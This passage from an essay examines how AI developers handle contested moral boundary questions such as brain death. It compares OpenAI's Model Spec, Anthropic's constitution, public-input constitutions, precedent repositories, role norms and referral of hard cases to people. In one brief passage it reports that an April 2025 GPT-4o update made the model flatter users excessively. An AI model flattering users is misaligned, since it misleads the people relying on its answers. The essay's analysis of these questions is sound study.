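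A different difficulty arises when a daughter asks a model, "Is my father dead?" Under the 2025 document, which separates factual questions from moral ones, models should answer factual questions with the position that has the strongest scientific support. The daughter's question looks factual. If the model classes it that way, it should answer "yes" and cite the accepted medical standard, but if it classes the question as moral, it should describe the dispute. Bernat would favor the factual reading and Veatch the moral one, so a model has to take a position in their argument before it can determine which rule of neutrality applies.

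The neutral stance is also only a default. A developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models can instruct them to argue for one side, and the document gives the example of a chatbot that opposes affirmative action. OpenAI concedes that the person using the chatbot may not know about the instruction. A transplant agency and an anti-abortion group could build advice services on the same model that give families opposite answers. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where third-party customization must not introduce biases that keep users from forming their own opinions.

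On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' increasing need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision kept the objective default and warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. That would rule out one tempting answer to *Dred Scott*, having the model predict how later generations will judge a practice and then act on the prediction. The model may raise that likely judgment as a consideration, but people have to make the decision.

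Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The ETHICS dataset has the same weakness. Uncontroversial examples are easier to publish, and a company has little incentive to print a worked answer about abortion.

Anthropic takes a different approach with its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move from a simple list of principles to teaching the model how to think. According to an interview in Lawfare, a law and national security site, the constitution is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. An essay in Lawfare reports that it prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social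 questions. So the two companies want much the same conduct on abortion, although Anthropic relies mainly on character and judgment and the other company mainly on rules.

They have differed more on AI itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that the constitution treats the moral status of AI models as a serious and unresolved question. Anthropic had already acted on that uncertainty in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have interests that such conversations harm. This is a rare example of someone acting near a boundary without first deciding where it lies, which was possible because ending a chat takes nothing important from anybody. A surgeon who was unsure whether a donor was dead would have no similarly harmless precaution.

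Written rules let outsiders check a model against a public standard, which they can't do with preferences learned by a scoring model. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. It gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI still acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A family can therefore read how a chatbot is supposed to handle their question, but they can't assume it will follow those rules.

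### Public input

The *Lawfare* essay objects that the values in Claude's constitution are those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. One response is to let more people write the rules. In a 2023 exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped the voters by their votes, and the organizers kept statements that had support across the groups.

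About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and its principles more often described good behavior than forbade bad behavior. Anthropic then trained one model on each document. Saffron Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and disability, and matched the other in mathematics and language. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where one might have expected a refusal.

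This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules. Developers can learn much less from it about contested boundaries, because the method removed statements that divided the groups, including those that put the common good above individual liberty and those that put liberty first. If participants had split over "The AI should say that brain-dead patients are dead", the method would have removed that principle too, and the model would have relied on its other training.

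OpenAI has also consulted the public, but it drafted the rules itself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules. In August 2025 the company published a larger study, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. They mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some rules and declined to change others. When it revised the Spec in October 2026, it again invited people to say where they disagree.

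Neither company has committed to accepting the results, so these exercises are closer to consultations than to legislation. That may be for the best on some questions, since a vote in 1857 would have excluded the enslaved people it most concerned. But voters can remove a legislature that defines death, and its statute stays in force until another vote changes it, whereas a company can revise its document at any time.

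### Learning from precedents

Some researchers think that asking people for principles is the wrong place to start. *Case Repositories* (2023), a project that OpenAI funded through a grant program on democratic input, proposes collecting decided cases instead. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers gather real questions that people might ask an AI system in some field.
2. Experts identify the features that should affect the answer.
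3. A language model varies those features to generate cases that nobody has asked about yet.
4. Members of the public judge possible responses to each case and improve them.

For brain death, the first case might be the daughter's question about her father. Experts might add which state he is in, his religion, whether the breathing test is complete and whether surgeons are waiting for his organs. The third step is the most valuable because it could produce combinations of these details that appear in no hospital record, and people would label them before a model had to classify them.

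*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with this team, gives the best argument for the approach. People who can't agree on a principle, or on what it means, can often agree about a particular case, and common-law judges have long relied on this. The history of brain death supports the argument, since Wikler, Rabbi Tendler and the President's Commission accepted the same verdict for different reasons.

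In an experiment, *Case Law Grounding* (2023) had people and language models make decisions either from written guidelines alone or with the help of similar past cases, after selecting which of those precedents applied. Decisions made with precedents came closer to those the communities had reached. This is a good result for moderating online comments, where new cases resemble past ones.

Cases involving a new technology are harder, because someone has to choose which features make two cases alike. A donor on a perfusion pump resembles other patients who have been declared dead, but also resembles patients with a beating heart whom doctors would never call dead. Retrieval software would return both sets of precedents, and Ross and the transplant surgeons would each find support in them. Courts can settle such a conflict because one judge has the authority to rule and a higher court can reverse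 the ruling. A repository of precedents needs both kinds of authority. If no one could reverse its rulings, a model trained on precedents from 1857 would keep citing *Dred Scott*.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms that the affected people have negotiated for a particular job, rather than people's combined preferences. Medicine shows why this is attractive. A doctor who privately believes that death comes only when the heart stops can still carry out the accepted examination and sign the certificate, because the job's standards don't depend on that belief. Most of the clinicians interviewed in Cleveland in 1989 had no consistent concept of death, yet nearly all gave the same label because they followed the standards of their role.

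The proposal also explains why one model might reasonably give different answers in different settings, none of which requires it to have settled what death is. In a hospital's record system, it should apply the state's statute and leave the examination to doctors. As a guide for families, it should report the law, mention that some people reject it, and explain how to ask for a second examination or a chaplain. An adviser run by a religious community could add that community's teaching, as long as users know who runs it.

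Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a philosophical case for negotiated norms and report no experiment, so the evidence comes from human institutions, and it is mixed. Negotiators agreed on the Uniform Determination of Death Act but failed to agree on a revision four decades later. A system bound to negotiated norms would have kept the old wording while doctors changed their practice, and its developer would have had to decide whether to follow the wording or the practice.

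Negotiation among the people affected can't settle who counts as a person, because it presupposes that everyone knows who those people are. Embryos, elephants and patients in a vegetative state can't negotiate, so others must either speak for them or leave them out, and giving them a spokesperson already grants part of what is in dispute. The Whanganui River, for example, has guardians only because New Zealand's parliament created the role. Negotiation can work well for defining death, however, because living people bargain over a standard that will one day apply to each of them.

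### Referring hard cases to people

A model could also pass a boundary case to a person instead of answering. The standard rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1970, compares the expected penalties of answering and referring. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a referral carries a penalty of c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the model should refer the case whenever 1 − p is greater than c. For example, if p = 0.81 and c = 0.1, the expected penalty of answering is 0.19, so the model should refer the case.

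Referral has worked in medicine when the correct diagnosis eventually becomes known. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a system called CoDoC that learns from past scans when to rely on an AI's reading and when to pass the scan to a doctor. On British breast-screening data, it reduced false alarms by 25 percent without missing more cancers. CoDoC could learn when to refer a scan because biopsies and later scans had shown which past readings were right.

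With brain death, 0.81 may instead be the share of people who would call the patient dead. If so, a referral to a randomly chosen person would return "alive" 19 percent of the time, and the family's answer would depend on who was on duty. Chow's rule assumes that the person knows better than the machine, but here perhaps no one does in the required sense. A person can still have the authority to settle an open case by ruling on it, as Hart's judge does, and has to give reasons that others can appeal. This is the strongest argument for referral, and it favors a court or a hospital ethics committee over an anonymous annotator.

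The model must also recognize hard cases. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 did this poorly. In *Speciesism in AI*, every model answered at least 43 percent of the moral questions with more than 90 percent confidence, although people have argued about the treatment of animals for centuries. A system that refers only the cases it is unsure of would have answered most of those questions itself. A cruder but safer method is to list the subjects to refer in advance, for instance by sending every question about donor status to a doctor regardless of the model's confidence.

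The number of cases limits how often a system can refer decisions to people. A large hospital might see a few dozen possible brain deaths in a year, so people can decide all of them, and the law requires a doctor to do so. OPTN's workgroup likewise chose referral for possible signs of life in a donor. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't have a committee review each user's case. It can give the daughter the name of the law, tell her that her father's doctors have to examine him before anyone may declare him dead, and suggest that she ask them whether they have finished.
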